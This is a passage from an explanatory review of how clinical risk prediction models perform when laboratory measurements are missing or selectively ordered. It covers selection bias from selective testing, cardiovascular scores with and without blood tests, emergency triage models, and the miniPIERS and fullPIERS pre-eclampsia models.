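| Measurements required | Test admissions kept | Deaths kept | Mortality among those kept |
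|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130,634 | 3,264 | 2.5% |
| The four in the formula | 45,413 (35%) | 2,334 (72%) | 5.1% |
| All those needed for the comparison | 28,988 (22%) | 1,891 (58%) | 6.5% |

These figures give some support to restricting the model to patients with all four test results. Clinicians had already ordered the four tests for most of the patients who died, and mortality among the 85,221 admissions without a complete set was only 1.1%. But that is still 930 deaths, more than a quarter of the total, among patients for whom the formula gives no prediction.

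Doctors ordered some measurements selectively, including albumin. When Meirman and colleagues reran their method using only ten measurements that were available for at least 90% of admissions, they could include 92% of the database. The new formula had an AUROC of 0.786, against 0.773 for the original. A model can therefore cover nearly all of a hospital's patients and still rank them about as well as the original formula ranked its narrower group. The higher AUROC does not prove that the new formula is better, because the two figures come from different groups of patients, and a group with many low-risk patients may be easier to rank.

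### When does selective testing bias a model?

Tested patients are usually sicker than untested ones, but this alone doesn't make a model wrong. Delord works out when this difference does make a model wrong. X and Z are as before, except that some patients now have a value of Z. S is 1 for patients who had the test and 0 for the rest. Delord uses W for the signs of illness that clinicians see but that are not in the model.

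Selection can follow two routes. On the internal route, clinicians use X to decide whom to test. Suppose age is in the model and they measure lactate mainly in patients over 70. The tested patients will be older and more likely to die than the untested ones, but a tested 75-year-old is no sicker than an untested one with the same X. A model fitted to the tested patients therefore gives the right risk for both. Delord shows that this is true however strongly X influences testing, provided that some patients of every kind are tested.

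On the external route, clinicians respond to W. For example, they might order a lactate test because a patient looks grey and clammy, an appearance the model does not record. Among 75-year-olds with the same X, tested patients are then sicker than untested ones. A reduced model fitted to the tested patients will therefore overestimate risk in the untested.

Suppose half of a group of patients with identical X have a lactate test. Lactate is high in 40% of the tested patients and 10% of the untested. The risk of death is 30% with a high lactate and 10% without, whether or not anyone measures it. The average risk is then 18% among the tested, 12% among the untested and 15% overall. A reduced model fitted to the tested patients predicts 18% for everybody, which is 6 percentage points too high for the untested.

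Delord splits the difference between the tested patients and the whole group into three parts:

P(Y | X, S = 1) − P(Y | X) = explained + residual + interaction

explained = ∫ P(Y | X, Z) d[P(Z | X, S = 1) − P(Z | X)]

residual = ∫ [P(Y | X, Z, S = 1) − P(Y | X, Z)] dP(Z | X)

In the example the left-hand side is 18% − 15% = 3 points. The error among the untested is twice as large because they make up half the group. The explained part comes from high values of Z being more common among the tested, and here it accounts for all 3 points. As with the two hospitals, measuring Z removes only this part. The residual part is the difference in risk that remains when Z is the same. It arises here when the signs that prompted the test provide information about the patient that the test result does not. For instance, if patients who look well do better than others with the same lactate, a full model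 fitted to the tested patients will overestimate the risk of the untested even when the hospital measures everyone's lactate. The interaction is zero if the remaining difference is the same at every value of Z.

Delord checked the theory on simulated patients. Each scenario had 1,000 datasets of 2,000 patients, about half of whom were tested. The table gives the average error among untested patients, in percentage points, for a yes-or-no outcome and a predictor that reflects disease severity. The last column uses the true values of Z for untested patients, which are available only in a simulation.

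| What prompts the test | Error of the reduced model | Error of the full model with the true Z |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Predictors in the model | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Other signs of disease | 5.25 | 2.79 |
| Both, with other signs a moderate influence | 3.34 | 1.72 |
| Both, with other signs a strong influence | 5.04 | 2.62 |

When other signs prompted the test, measuring Z in everyone would have removed only about half of the error. In another set of simulations, where Z carried no information about the disease, testing prompted by other signs produced an error of 5.22 points whether or not the model included Z.

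Delord also applied the method to a public dataset of real intensive care records, in which lactate was the selectively measured predictor. Of 11,362 stays, 50.6% had a lactate result from the first 24 hours. Mortality was 18.4% among the tested patients and 10.3% among the untested. The reduced model used age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, level of consciousness and four routine blood tests. W consisted of two facts outside the model, namely whether the patient was on a ventilator and whether staff had taken an arterial blood sample. Ventilation was more common among the tested (78% against 44%). Both facts helped predict who would have a lactate test even after Delord adjusted for all the model's predictors, so testing had followed the external route as well as the internal one.

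Delord fitted the reduced model to the tested patients and then applied it to the untested patients. It predicted an average mortality of 12.3% for them, but their actual mortality was 10.3%. The overestimate was 1.95 percentage points before rounding, with an uncertainty interval of 0.75 to 3.17. The recorded predictors therefore accounted for about 6 of the 8 points of difference in mortality between the two groups, and the remaining 2 points are the overestimate. This error is smaller than in most of the simulations, but it is still nearly a fifth of the untested patients' actual risk.

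Delord imputed the missing lactates from tested patients with similar recorded predictors and ran the full model, but the error was 2.00 points, practically the same as before. The imputed values are estimates of what lactate would have been if the untested patients had been as sick as the tested ones.

The kidney data show signs of the same problem. Cleary and colleagues built a model without urine albumin and fitted it to patients with and without a urine albumin test. Walker and Lees observe that the model tended to underestimate risk in tested patients and overestimate it in untested ones. They suggest that unmeasured factors influence both the decision to test and the risk of kidney failure.

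A hospital can check for this error in its own records using only X, the outcome and a note of who had the test. An analyst fits the reduced model to the tested patients, applies it to the untested patients and compares the average prediction with their average outcome. If the two differ, Delord advises recalibrating the model separately for each group, since a single adjustment cannot correct errors that differ between the groups.

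### Does restriction protect patients?

A defender of restriction could argue that a patient who gets no prediction is safe from a wrong one. Restriction also guarantees that every input is the patient's own measured value, so the model loses no information. Delord notes that a model built on selected patients may still work in other populations where clinicians select patients for testing in the same way.

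Using the model only where every variable is measured does not guarantee that its predictions are right. In Stockholm, more than twice as many of the tested patients developed kidney failure as the four-predictor equation had predicted. When Meirman and colleagues applied their mortality formula to patients at other American hospitals who had all four measurements, its calibration slope was 0.69, so its predictions were too extreme.

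The protection also depends on testing habits, which vary between places. In Stockholm, high blood pressure was more common among tested patients than untested ones, while in Glasgow people with a hospital record of high blood pressure were less likely to have the test. Habits can also change within a hospital, and restriction will change them if it encourages doctors to test more. The newly tested patients will resemble those who previously went untested. In Delord's simulations, the full model overestimated the risk of such patients by roughly 2 to 5 points, even with every input measured, when signs outside the model had influenced testing. A hospital that widens its testing should therefore expect to recalibrate the model.

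Finally, doctors still have to make decisions about patients who don't get a prediction, and restricting the model can leave these patients worse off if it has replaced an older rule. Until 2021, NICE advised doctors to refer anyone with an eGFR below 30. It then replaced this criterion with a five-year risk above 5% on the kidney failure equation. The other main criteria, a very high urine albumin or a sustained fall in eGFR, stayed the same. A patient with a stable eGFR below 30 and no urine test qualified for referral under the old guidance but doesn't under the new.

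Walker and colleagues compared the two sets of criteria in 1,352 people who went on to develop kidney failure. Most met both on the same day. Another 116 met the new criteria first, on average 6.2 years before their kidneys failed, so the equation can give valuable early warning. But 239 met the old criteria first. Missing tests are a likely reason, since 65% of the 1,352 had no urine albumin result from around the time of their diagnosis. Keeping the eGFR threshold for patients without a urine test would have let doctors still refer them to a specialist under the old criteria, and would have changed nothing for patients whose risk doctors could calculate with the equation.

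## How much accuracy do long-term risk scores lose without laboratory tests?

A reduced model can make predictions for patients whom a restricted model leaves out. Researchers have studied the resulting loss of accuracy most thoroughly in cardiovascular disease. Doctors use ten-year risk scores to decide who should take drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, but most scores need blood tests that many clinics in poorer countries cannot afford. Several research groups have therefore published two versions of their scores, one with laboratory tests and one without.

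### How the two versions differ

The World Health Organization (WHO) released its current models in 2019, fitted to data from 376,177 people in 85 cohorts (Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues, 2019, *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*). Globorisk has the same predictors and was built from eight American cohorts (Ueda, Woodward and colleagues, 2017, *Laboratory-based and office-based risk scores*). The Framingham score of 2008 comes from a long-running study in one Massachusetts town. All three use body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) in place of laboratory results, but the Framingham score does not drop the same predictors as the other two.

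| Score | Predictors in both versions | Only with laboratory tests | Only without |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO 2019 | Age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure | Total cholesterol, diabetes | BMI |
| Globorisk | Age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure | Total cholesterol, diabetes | BMI |
| Framingham 2008 | Age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, diabetes | Total and HDL cholesterol | BMI |

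Ueda and colleagues chose BMI because excess weight raises both cholesterol and blood glucose, and because poor diet and inactivity raise BMI, cholesterol and glucose. BMI is therefore correlated with the laboratory measurements it replaces, like the bedside sign in the two-hospital example.

The developers refitted each model without the laboratory variables instead of just deleting those terms, so the remaining coefficients changed. In the Framingham score for women, the hazard ratio for smoking (the factor by which smoking multiplies the rate of events) rises from 1.70 to 1.86 without cholesterol, and the ratio for diabetes rises from 2.00 to 2.18. The WHO team then recalibrated its models to local disease rates and average risk factors in 21 regions, and the Globorisk team did the same for 182 countries. After recalibration, their versions without laboratory tests still give the same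 risk to two people who differ only in whether they have diabetes.

### Comparisons in the same people

*Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions* (Alemu, Alemu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that had tested both versions of a score on the same people. The review included only tests outside the population in which the score was developed, and it excluded scores recalibrated to the new population because recalibration could hide a difference between the versions. Nine studies qualified, with 1,238,562 participants in 46 cohorts.

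These studies supplied 30 pairs of c-statistics. The median was 0.74 both with and without laboratory tests, and the median absolute difference within a pair was 0.01. The difference was below 0.025 in 26 pairs and between 0.025 and 0.05 in the other four, three of which came from INTERHEART, a score built from an international study of heart attacks.

The developers' own cohorts show a similar pattern:

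| Score and outcome | With laboratory tests | Without |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, heart disease, women | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| WHO, heart disease, men | 0.689 | 0.666 |
| WHO, stroke, women | 0.744 | 0.737 |
| WHO, stroke, men | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Globorisk, cardiovascular disease, both sexes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Framingham, cardiovascular disease, women | 0.793 | 0.785 |
| Framingham, cardiovascular disease, men | 0.763 | 0.749 |

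The WHO models lose less accuracy for stroke than for heart disease, probably because cholesterol hardly predicts stroke in these data. An extra millimole per litre of cholesterol raises a woman's rate of heart disease by 23% but her rate of stroke by only about 5%, and the increase for stroke may be due to chance.

Calibration was often poor, but usually in both the laboratory and non-laboratory versions of a score. Both Framingham versions overestimated risk in Australia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and an American cohort, and both WHO versions overestimated it in China. The INTERHEART score had a calibration slope of 0.88 in China with laboratory tests and 0.81 without, so both versions' predictions were too extreme. Alemu and colleagues found no evidence that either version was generally better calibrated. However, most of this evidence is from 22 pairs of calibration plots, and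 only seven pairs of slopes were reported. A plot for a whole population can also look good even if the model underestimates risk in one group and overestimates it in another.

Only five of the 24 countries in the review were low-income or lower-middle-income by its count: Bangladesh, India, Iran, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. This gap is serious because a reduced model depends on how common the missing predictor is among people with the same values of the others. *Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores* (Mahajan, Mallinson and colleagues, 2026) studied adults in villages and small towns near Hyderabad. The men had an average BMI of 20.5 and 7.4% had diabetes, whereas men in the cohorts behind the WHO models had a median BMI of 25.6 and 4.9% had diabetes. The definitions of diabetes differed slightly, but the Indian men were much thinner and no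 less likely to have it. A model that uses weight to help predict diabetes will tend to miss it in such a population.

### Why the c-statistic barely changes

A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 can matter, because the c-statistic changes little when a predictor is added, even an important one. For example, 4.6% of women in the WHO cohorts had diabetes, which multiplied their rate of heart disease by 2.91. If diabetes were unrelated to the other predictors, about 12% of the women who developed heart disease would have had it. When a woman who develops heart disease is compared with one who does not, neither has diabetes in about five pairs out of six, so knowing about diabetes cannot change which of them the model ranks higher. A model with diabetes as its only predictor would have a c-statistic of about 0.54, which is little better than guessing.

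Age already puts many of the remaining pairs in the right order. The rate of heart disease in women rises by a factor of 1.66 for every five years of age, so it is more than seven times as high at 70 as at 50. The c-statistic depends only on ranking, so raising a woman's predicted risk from 3% to 8% changes it only if she moves above another woman in the ranking.

Alemu and colleagues therefore place more weight on hazard ratios, which were 2.91 for diabetes and 1.14 for BMI in the WHO models for women. Comparing these two ratios somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the first is for having diabetes versus not having it, while the second is for a difference of 5 BMI units, and many people differ by more than that. A large hazard ratio for an uncommon condition also affects few patients, though the effect on those patients can be large.

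Take a 60-year-old woman who has diabetes and does not smoke. Her systolic blood pressure is 140, her total cholesterol is 6 mmol/L and her BMI is 30. In the WHO models, a woman of 60 with average-type reference values (a blood pressure of 120, cholesterol of 6 or BMI of 25, no diabetes, no smoking) has a 98.9% chance of avoiding heart disease for ten years. Anyone else's risk is

risk = 1 − 0.989^(product of the hazard ratios)

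In the model with laboratory tests, her blood pressure contributes a factor of 1.38 and her diabetes a factor of 2.91. Their product is 4.02, so her risk of heart disease is 1 − 0.989^4.02, or 4.3%. In the model without laboratory tests, her blood pressure contributes 1.40 and her BMI 1.14. Their product is 1.60, so her risk is 1 − 0.989^1.60, or 1.8%. The stroke models work the same way.

| Ten-year risk | With laboratory tests | Without |
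|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Stroke | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Either | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Either, for the same woman without diabetes | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The non-laboratory version estimates her risk at 3.4% whether or not she has diabetes. That is close to the full model's estimate if she doesn't have diabetes, but less than half of it if she does.

These are risks before regional recalibration. If she lived where both diseases were three times as common, which is roughly within the range of the WHO's regional adjustments, her estimated risk would be about 22% with laboratory tests and 10% without. At a treatment threshold of 20%, she would qualify for treatment only under the version with laboratory tests.

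Two versions of a score can select different numbers of people even when they have the same c-statistic. *Developing Non-Laboratory Cardiovascular Risk Assessment Charts* (Hassannejad, Mansourian and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of an Iranian score in 5,432 adults in Isfahan, 705 of whom had a cardiovascular event. Both versions had a c-statistic of 0.73. At a threshold of 10%, the laboratory version identified 124 of the 705 and selected 166 people who had no event. The non-laboratory version identified 223 and wrongly selected 454. Both classified over 80% of people correctly, but this was easy because 87% had no event. Both also placed surprisingly few people above 10%, given that 13% had an event. The difference between the versions lies in the level of the predicted risks, so recalibration might remove much of it, although it could not do so for the woman with diabetes.

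### Who changes category?

Kaptoge and colleagues applied the laboratory and non-laboratory versions of the WHO risk score to health surveys, mostly from low-income and middle-income countries. Of the people whom the laboratory version put above 20% risk, the non-laboratory version also put about 65% of the men and 35% of the women above that threshold. The figures were only 45% for men and 25% for women among those with diabetes, compared with 85% and 95% among those without it.

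These percentages imply that about half of the high-risk men and six in seven of the high-risk women had diabetes, which explains why the non-laboratory version misses more women. Women without diabetes seldom reach 20% on the laboratory version, so a model that does not account for diabetes misses most of the women who reach that threshold.

Ueda and colleagues found the same weakness in Globorisk. Across ten countries, the non-laboratory version underestimated risk in people with diabetes by 23% to 75%, depending on age and country. It still placed at least 85% of adults in the same risk category as the laboratory version, because most adults are at low risk on any score. In low- and middle-income countries, however, it identified 33% to 83% of the people whose risk was above 20% on the laboratory version.

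In the Indian study, Mahajan and colleagues calculated all four scores for 2,465 adults aged 40 to 74. They used a weighted kappa to measure how well two scores agreed on whether a person was at low, intermediate or high risk. A weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts neighbouring categories as partial agreement.

| | WHO | Globorisk |
|---|---|---|
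| People at 20% risk or more, with laboratory tests | 42 | 213 |
| People at 20% risk or more, without | 22 | 218 |
| Agreement between versions, everyone | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Agreement between versions, people with diabetes | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Average underestimate in people with diabetes, in percentage points | 4.2 | 10.4 |

For both scores, the versions with and without laboratory tests differed by less than one percentage point on average. But leaving out the tests cut the number of people at high risk on the WHO score by almost half. The number hardly changed on Globorisk, even though the scores of people with diabetes fell by more than ten points on average, because other people moved into the high-risk group. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of version, as Globorisk put five times as many people at high risk as the WHO score did. Mahajan and colleagues had no data on later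 heart attacks or strokes, so they could not tell which score was right. Both versions of each score were higher in people with thicker or stiffer arteries, but this does not show that either score gives the right level of risk.

Leaving out laboratory tests can raise the number of people classed as high risk as well as lower it. *Comparison of WHO laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based CVD risk charts among hypertensive adults* covers 319 patients at primary care centres in Ghana and Nigeria. The laboratory-based chart classed 11 of them as high risk, and the non-laboratory-based chart classed 14.

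Agreement was also high in South Africa with a different reduced score, which replaces cholesterol with BMI but keeps diabetes. *Comparative assessment of absolute cardiovascular disease risk characterization from non-laboratory-based risk assessment* (Gaziano, Pandya and colleagues, 2013) compared this score with the Framingham laboratory version in 14,772 adults from 13 surveys. The two scores agreed on whether risk was high or low for 89.8% of men and 93.9% of women. Gaziano and colleagues matched the thresholds by rank, so if Framingham labelled 15% of people as high risk, the other score labelled its top 15%. This removes any difference in calibration from the comparison, and they had no outcome data to check either score against.

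Agreement figures like 94% are compatible with much disagreement about who is at high risk. *A Comparative Assessment of Non-Laboratory-Based versus Commonly Used ... Risk Scores* (Pandya, Weinstein and Gaziano, 2011) applied the same score and method to 5,999 American adults. At the stricter threshold, which labelled 4.2% of women as high risk, the non-laboratory score agreed with four laboratory scores for 96.6% to 97.9% of women. Labelling every woman low risk would have given 95.8% agreement. Since each score labels the same number of women as high risk, half of those who change category must move from high to low. They make up 25% to 40% of the women whom a laboratory score would label as high risk. For men, the corresponding share is 10% to 15%. Many of these people may be close to the threshold, where a small change in risk is enough to move them.

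### Urine albumin in heart and kidney scores

Some risk scores that use blood tests, such as the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, also have a version for sites that lack one additional test. According to *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*, the developers built PREVENT from records of over 3 million adults in 25 datasets and tested the equations on over 3 million more from another 21.

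The base PREVENT equation requires laboratory tests. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* lists its predictors, which include total and HDL cholesterol and the kidney filtration rate (eGFR), as well as age, blood pressure, BMI, diabetes, smoking and current medication. The full equation adds urine albumin, haemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood glucose over recent months) and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Three other versions each add only one of these. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* notes that the developers recommend the full version when the variables are available. A clinic missing any of the additional measurements can therefore use an equation fitted without them.

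*Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* reports how much the additions can change one person's ten-year risk when everything else is average. The ranges for people aged 50 are:

| Predictor and range | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Urine albumin, 0 to 1,000 mg/g | 0.9% to 4.0% | 1.3% to 6.2% |
| Haemoglobin A1c in people with diabetes, 6.5% to 15% | 3.6% to 10.2% | 5.0% to 12.5% |
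| Neighbourhood deprivation, lowest to highest tenth | 1.6% to 2.0% | 2.5% to 3.3% |

The base equation does not include urine albumin, so it gives the same risk to women at either end of the first range. Albumin values near 1,000 are far above normal, so few people are affected this strongly. Deprivation changes the risk much less, even between the least and most deprived. A site that can add only one measurement would lose little by leaving out deprivation, at least for the ordinary patient in this example.

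The kidney failure risk equation also uses urine albumin as its fourth predictor, but has a three-predictor version that omits it. The two versions are hard to compare fairly in routine records when only selected patients have their urine albumin measured, as in Stockholm and Glasgow.

Comparing two versions of a model can be misleading when each was tested on different patients. For a different outcome, the onset of chronic kidney disease, *Development and Validation of a Canadian Prediction Equation for Incident CKD* reports a five-year AUROC in Ontario of 0.892 for the version with urine albumin and 0.900 for the version without it. The two figures apparently come from different groups of patients, and the version without the test may have scored higher only because its group was easier to rank by risk. Alemu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions only within the same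 population.

### Can screening do without the tests?

The case for omitting laboratory tests is strongest when the score still includes diabetes. In the American study, 118 men and 58 women died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The non-laboratory score had a c-statistic of 0.782 in men, compared with 0.776 for Framingham. In women, it had 0.809 compared with 0.834, a difference that is hard to explain by chance alone. The non-laboratory score still did slightly better in women than SCORE (0.792), a European laboratory score that includes cholesterol but not diabetes. That difference could be due to chance, since only 58 women died, but it fits the other evidence that diabetes matters more than cholesterol.

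Leaving cholesterol out of a risk score also saves money. Gaziano and colleagues estimated that a cholesterol test and the return visit cost more than $30 in South Africa, while a year's supply of a generic statin could cost less than $20. Testing all adults every five years would cost about $110 million a year, nearly twice the $60 million needed to treat everyone above 20% risk. A score that needs no blood test also lets a clinician decide on treatment at the first visit, before the patient can be lost to follow-up.

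Even the non-laboratory version of Globorisk, which omits diabetes, did reasonably well when Ueda and colleagues checked it against outcomes. Of the 3,005 people in the American cohorts who went on to have a cardiovascular event, the laboratory version had put 65.1% above a 10% risk and the non-laboratory version 62.6%. The loss looks larger in the surveys because they use higher thresholds in poorer countries and treat the laboratory version as correct, although some people selected only by the non-laboratory version will also have heart attacks.

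Although the average loss of accuracy is small, it falls mainly on people with diabetes. Decades of follow-up have shown that they have a higher rate of heart attacks and strokes, so a score that omits diabetes underestimates their risk. They are also a large share of the people a screening programme is meant to find. The evidence therefore supports leaving cholesterol out of the score much more strongly than leaving out diabetes.

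The simplest remedy is to ask patients whether they have diabetes, as in the Framingham and Iranian non-laboratory versions, but this finds only people who have already been diagnosed. In the Isfahan cohort, 5.8% of men and 8.6% of women reported diabetes, whereas blood tests found it in 9.3% and 12.6%, so asking missed about a third of cases. The proportion missed could be higher where fewer people have had a glucose test.

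A clinic could also use the non-laboratory version first and order blood tests only for people who score above a threshold. Kaptoge and colleagues found that more than 97% of people above 20% on the WHO laboratory version were above 10% on the non-laboratory version, so the clinic could test everyone above 10%. Ueda and colleagues calculated that finding 95% of high-risk people this way with Globorisk would require testing between 11% and 50% of adults in low-income and middle-income countries. The plan looked efficient in Uganda, China and Jamaica, but half of the women in Cambodia and half of the men in Mexico would have needed tests. The number of people tested also depends on the score. If everyone at 10% or more were tested, 311 of the 2,465 Indian adults would have needed tests with the WHO score, compared with 1,259 with Globorisk.

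## How much accuracy do acute-care models lose with fewer measurements?

In studies that compared larger and smaller acute-care models on the same patients, the smaller model's AUROC was usually between 0.01 and 0.09 lower. Larger gaps in the literature come from models tested on different patients or built with different statistical methods. By comparison, leaving blood tests out of a ten-year cardiovascular score usually lowers its c-statistic by only about 0.01, partly because much of the score's ability to rank patients by risk comes from age. Blood tests could matter more in acute illness, because a test taken on arrival can show that an organ is already failing.

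### Emergency triage with vital signs only

The loss of nearly 0.09 comes from a study of emergency department patients. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) tested predictions of which of 10,000 adults would die in hospital, using only information from the first hour after arrival. Of these patients, 12.1% died. Their data came from the emergency records linked to MIMIC-IV, the database that Meirman and colleagues used for their mortality formula.

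The larger version of each model used inputs that included vital signs, level of consciousness, oxygen support, age, sex, ethnicity, main complaint, pain, a triage urgency rating and five blood tests. The smaller version used only vital signs, consciousness and indicators of breathing and oxygen support, to imitate conditions after a mass-casualty disaster. Solaiman and colleagues trained both versions from scratch and tested them on the same patients, who were not in the training data. The AUROCs are averages over five random splits of the data.

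| Type of model | All information | Vital signs only |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| TabNet (a neural network) | 0.786 | 0.744 |
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| Random forest (many separate decision trees) | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.704 |

The loss in AUROC from using fewer predictors depends on the method. It is 0.085 for LightGBM and 0.016 for the random forest. Logistic regression did better with fewer predictors, which suggests that it handled the larger set badly. A hospital would choose the best model for the data it has, so the relevant loss is the drop in the best AUROC, from 0.809 to 0.755.

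The results are less reassuring when measured by average precision, which is the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all possible thresholds. A model that ranked patients at random would score about 0.12 here. XGBoost scored 0.382 with all the information and 0.296 with vital signs only, so it lost about a third of its advantage over random ranking. Solaiman and colleagues do not report calibration for either version, so it is unclear whether a doctor could rely on the predicted risks themselves.

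A hospital without a laboratory would probably lose less accuracy than these figures suggest, because the smaller version also lacks age, sex and the main complaint, which any hospital can record. In one split of the data, XGBoost's average precision fell by 0.099 when it had only vital signs. Adding the triage observations recovered 0.071 of that, and adding the blood tests recovered less. But some triage observations depend on skilled staff, because the urgency rating is a judgement about how ill the patient looks.

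One set of results is hard to believe. When Solaiman and colleagues removed a single vital sign from the smaller XGBoost model, its AUROC fell from 0.750 to between 0.586 and 0.599, whichever sign they removed. Yet a model with breathing rate alone scored 0.602, and four vital signs should not do worse than one of them. These runs probably also left out consciousness and oxygen support, which were among the most influential predictors in the model with vital signs only, though the paper does not confirm this. If so, these two bedside observations would add about 0.15 to the AUROC, more than everything else in the hospital record adds.

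The results for a second outcome, admission to intensive care within 24 hours, are easier to interpret. Average precision was 0.815 with all the information and 0.719 with vital signs only. Removing a single vital sign from the smaller set lowered it by a further 0.018 to 0.040, with the largest reduction for blood pressure. The remaining signs could make up for most of what the missing one had contributed.

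### Deaths after discharge in Uganda

*Prediction models for post-discharge mortality among under-five children with suspected sepsis* (Wiens, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports much smaller losses in accuracy. The study followed children whom six Ugandan hospitals had admitted with a suspected severe infection and then sent home. Within six months of discharge, 257 of 3,349 infants under six months old (7.7%) and 233 of 4,830 older children (4.8%) died.

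Wiens and colleagues first built large models from everything they had recorded at admission, then reduced them to the eight or so most important predictors. The AUROCs below come from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to nine-tenths of the children and tests it on the remaining tenth.

| Age group | Predictors in large model | AUROC of large model | AUROC of small model |
|---|---|---|---|
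| Under 6 months | 41 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 6 to 60 months | 19 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Removing 33 of the infants' 41 predictors therefore lowered the cross-validated AUROC by about 0.01. When Wiens and colleagues tested the infant models on the same children they had used to fit them, the AUROC was 0.81 with all 41 predictors and 0.77 with eight, a loss about four times as large. Much of the larger model's apparent advantage came from overfitting to chance patterns that did not recur in other children.

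They also produced three small versions for each age group, so that hospitals could choose one that fits the data they collect. The first used only common clinical variables, the second could add social variables, and the third could draw on anything in the dataset. In that order, the AUROCs were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.76 for infants and 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75 for older children.

For infants this agreement is unsurprising, because the three versions are almost the same model. The clinical version includes a bulging fontanelle (the soft spot on a baby's skull). The other two versions are identical and replace it with the time the family took to reach the hospital. Blood lactate and glucose were available for the infants, but neither was in the final list of variables.

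The versions for older children differ more. The clinical version includes a coma score, breathing rate and temperature. The social version replaces these with the household's water source and whether the family treats its water. It ranks children by risk just as well, perhaps because a death months later depends more on malnutrition and poverty than on how ill the child was at admission. The same substitution might work badly in a model that predicts deaths in the first 48 hours.

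Wiens and colleagues report good calibration at low predicted risks, where most children fell, but too few children had predicted risks above about 40% to judge calibration there. Brier scores were 0.07 for every version of the infant model and 0.04 for every version of the model for older children, but these matching scores are weak evidence that the versions are equally good. Predicting the average risk for every child would score 0.071 in infants (average risk 7.7%) and 0.046 in older children (4.8%). When deaths are this rare, Brier scores rounded to two decimal places can hardly distinguish a useful model from one that predicts the same risk for everyone.

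### Pre-eclampsia with and without blood tests

fullPIERS and miniPIERS are the best-known pair of larger and smaller models in obstetrics. Both estimate the chance that a woman will die or have a serious complication within 48 hours. fullPIERS is for women with pre-eclampsia and uses the week of pregnancy, chest pain or breathlessness, oxygen saturation, and three blood tests: platelet count, creatinine and a liver enzyme. Payne, Hutcheon and colleagues (*A Risk Prediction Model for the Assessment and Triage of Women*, 2014) developed miniPIERS for clinics without a laboratory. They used data on 2,081 women with any kind of high blood pressure in pregnancy at hospitals in Brazil, Fiji, Pakistan, South Africa and Uganda.

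With its coefficients rounded, miniPIERS is:

log-odds = −5.77 − 1.07 × ln(weeks of pregnancy) + 1.34 × ln(systolic blood pressure) − 0.30 if she has given birth before + 0.42 if headache or disturbed vision + 0.85 if chest pain or breathlessness + 1.18 if vaginal bleeding with abdominal pain + a term for protein in the urine

The last term is −0.22, 0.42 or 0.51 for dipstick readings of 2+, 3+ or 4+, and zero for lower readings. For a woman in her first pregnancy at 36 weeks, with a systolic pressure of 160, no symptoms and no protein in her urine, the estimated risk is 5.7%. A headache raises it to 8.5%, and a headache with breathlessness raises it to 18%. These estimates do not depend on her platelet count, even if it is dangerously low.

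Payne and colleagues suggest sending women with a predicted risk of 25% or more to a hospital that can provide emergency care. In their own data, 108 of the 261 women who had a complication within 48 hours met this threshold, as did 148 women who did not have one. The model was well calibrated except among the tenth of women with the highest predicted risks, whose actual risk it slightly underestimated. The AUROC was 0.768, or about 0.73 after correction for overfitting.

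fullPIERS had an AUROC of 0.88 in the women used to develop it. It is tempting to subtract one figure from the other and conclude that doing without blood tests costs 0.11, but the two groups of women were very different. The fullPIERS women were in high-income countries, and more of them had confirmed pre-eclampsia.

Payne and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by applying miniPIERS to 1,300 women from the fullPIERS study. Its AUROC was 0.713, which makes the gap between the two models 0.17. But fullPIERS had the advantage of being tested on the women it was built from, whereas miniPIERS was built in other countries with different care. The 1,300 also included only women recruited after the study's procedures changed. Complications were about half as common among them as in the miniPIERS cohort (6.5% against 12.5%), so Payne and colleagues adjusted the model's intercept before testing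 it. The results therefore do not show how well calibrated the original miniPIERS would have been for these women. To isolate the effect of the blood tests, researchers would have to refit fullPIERS without them and test both versions on the same new patients.

The results for fullPIERS alone show how much the choice of patients matters. *Placental growth factor for the prognosis of women with preeclampsia* lists several earlier tests of the model, and *Preventing deaths due to the hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* reports one from two Dutch referral hospitals. Montgomery-Csobán, Kavanagh and colleagues (2024) report another result in *Machine learning-enabled maternal risk assessment for women with pre-eclampsia*, which combined data on women from 11 countries.

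| Model | Women it was tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| fullPIERS | Two Dutch referral hospitals | 0.97 |
| fullPIERS | Its development cohort | 0.88 |
| fullPIERS | A later group of women | 0.82 |
| fullPIERS | An external validation cohort | 0.81 |
| fullPIERS | Women with early-onset pre-eclampsia | 0.80 |
| fullPIERS | A cohort in the United States | 0.68 |
| fullPIERS | A sample from 11 countries | 0.68 |
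| miniPIERS | Its development cohort | 0.77 |
| miniPIERS | Women from the fullPIERS study | 0.71 |

The AUROC of fullPIERS varies by 0.29 across these groups, even though it uses the same predictors in all of them. In two groups, it is lower than either miniPIERS result. The gap between 0.88 and 0.77 is therefore weak evidence about the value of blood tests, although these results do not show that miniPIERS is the better model.

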